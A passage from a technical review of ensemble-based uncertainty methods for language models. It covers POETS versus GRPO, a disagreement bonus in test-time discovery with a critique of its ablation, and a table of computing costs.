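The 16 members share a backbone, and each adds its own rank-128 adapter to the output layer. Training also updates the backbone, so this does not test frozen features. Two measures keep the members different from one another. Each member's training counts each generated answer a random number of times, averaging 1, which amounts to resampling the data. The adapters also have learning rates 10 to 100 times the backbone's.

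The main baseline is GRPO, a standard method that generates a group of answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. POETS with one member is essentially GRPO. Menet and colleagues compared the methods on searches for stable proteins, drug-like molecules and quantum circuits, and on mathematics and programming problems, with 25 random seeds. POETS generally found good solutions with fewer attempts. Its advantage was largest when training reused earlier answers, which helped POETS but made GRPO converge too early on mediocre candidates.

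Menet and colleagues used a programming test to check whether the additional parameters explained the gain from POETS. They trained Qwen3-8B on 175 contest problems, with rewards based on two or three public tests per problem, then checked the programs on about 37 hidden tests per problem. They also gave GRPO a fast-learning adapter on the output layer. GRPO overfitted to the public tests, while the improvement from POETS carried over to the hidden ones, so one extra adapter was not enough to produce the gain. In other tests, performance improved as the ensemble grew to about eight members, and resampling was important for keeping the members different.

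It is less clear that the members' disagreement is accurate. On the molecule task, Menet and colleagues correlated the variance of the implied rewards with the squared error of their mean. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.50, which they call near-perfect because even an ideal ensemble could not exceed 0.577. To see where this limit comes from, write v for the predicted variance and suppose the squared error is vZ², with Z a standard normal variable independent of v. If v has mean m and variance V across molecules, the correlation is

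1 / √(3 + 2m²/V)

which is always below 1/√3, or 0.577. The correlations are high by this standard. But doubling every predicted variance would leave them unchanged, so they support using the variance to rank candidates and don't show that its size is right. The model in this test had 47 million weights, far fewer than Qwen3-8B.

The developer also partly controls how much the members disagree. Menet and colleagues recommend choosing an adapter learning rate that makes disagreement rise almost to its maximum within the first 5% of training and then slowly decline. They measure disagreement over whole answers, where small differences add up. If two members' log probabilities differ by an average of 0.01 per token, they differ by 10 over a thousand tokens. The measure reaches its maximum of log 16, or about 2.8, once the members' answers hardly overlap. It can therefore be close to its maximum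 even when the members disagree only slightly about each token.

### A bonus for disagreement in test-time discovery

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* introduced TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a language model on one open problem while a program scores its solutions. Only the best solution counts, but ordinary training raises the average score and tends to settle on one familiar approach. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by rewarding the model for solutions on which ensemble members disagree.

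One study trained five rank-16 adapters on a frozen Qwen3-8B. For each solution, it computed the mutual information between the next token and the choice of adapter at every position, then averaged the highest 7% of these values. Solutions with more disagreement by this measure than others in the same group received a bonus in training. A separate penalty pushed the adapters to respond to different directions in their inputs, because without it they soon became nearly identical.

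The table shows the best score in each run, where higher is better. Two tasks concern inequalities for autocorrelated functions, the third packs 26 circles into a square, and the fourth is a minimum-overlap problem posed by Paul Erdős.

| Task | Baseline | With disagreement bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation, first task | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | +0.4% |
| Autocorrelation, second task | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | +0.4% |
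| Circle packing | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | +0.2% |
| Minimum overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | −0.03% |

Small gains can matter when the aim is to break a record, and the new method also kept producing more kinds of solution. But each result comes from one random seed, and the best of a few hundred attempts can vary considerably between runs. Riaz and colleagues used an early-stopping feature on only two tasks, after trial runs showed where it reduced the best score. On the second autocorrelation task, the feature lowered the best score by 0.0148, nearly five times the reported gain. They also describe the baseline inconsistently, with one adapter in one place and five in another.

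The ablation by Riaz and colleagues does not isolate the bonus. On circle packing, removing the penalty that keeps the adapters apart reduced average disagreement from 0.022 to 0.0000066 and returned the best score to the baseline's 2.6302. They infer that the bonus had vanished, but it would have kept its size and become mostly meaningless, because their formula rescales disagreement within each group to a standard deviation of 1. Values of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00003 therefore produce the same bonuses as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

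The penalty could also help without the bonus, because the five adapters take turns generating solutions and making them different produces more varied attempts. Removing only the bonus would test this. Until someone runs that comparison, the results support using varied adapters more than using mutual information to guide them.

### Measured running costs

The benefit of each design has to justify the computing resources it uses. The table combines published measurements with the counts of weights and operations from sections 2 and 5. The figures for heads come from Menet and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B with 16 heads on one processor. Most of the figures for adapters come from Samplawski and colleagues. The rows for last-layer distributions and epinets use counts, which can understate real running times.

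| Design | Training | Memory | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over the last layer | One head, or one pass over the data for Laplace | Under 1% extra for four answers; unmanageable for a full vocabulary with full covariances | About 1 pass |
| 16 heads, shared backbone trained | 26% longer per training step; 7.7% longer including generation | 16.8% more at the peak of training | No extra time when one head generates each answer |
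| Adapters in every layer, ten samples | 5–20 minutes for a typical run; ten adapters to train for an ensemble | About the same as one adapter | 10 passes |
| Laplace-LoRA | One ordinary run, then the curvature | Far more than the other adapter methods | Slower than one ordinary pass |
| Epinet | A tenth as many passes through the data as the base network on ImageNet | About 0.6% more weights on Llama-2 | About 1 pass with few classes; 2 passes for 50 samples over 32,000 tokens |

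The sampling methods on adapters use little memory because they compute samples one after another, but this also makes them slow. Samplawski and colleagues found none significantly faster than the rest. Laplace-LoRA avoids the ten passes, but its memory use grew steeply with model size, whereas *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* had reported an overhead of only 1–5%. The two studies used different models and adapted different layers, and prediction with this method requires the gradient of every logit, so the overhead may depend heavily on the setting.

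The amount of computation also depends on what the user does with the ensemble. Thompson sampling needs only one member for each answer, so even an ensemble of full adapters can generate answers at the speed of a single model. Measuring disagreement requires every member to process the same input, so heads that share one forward pass need less computation when choosing comparisons, where the program must score many candidate answers for every label it requests.
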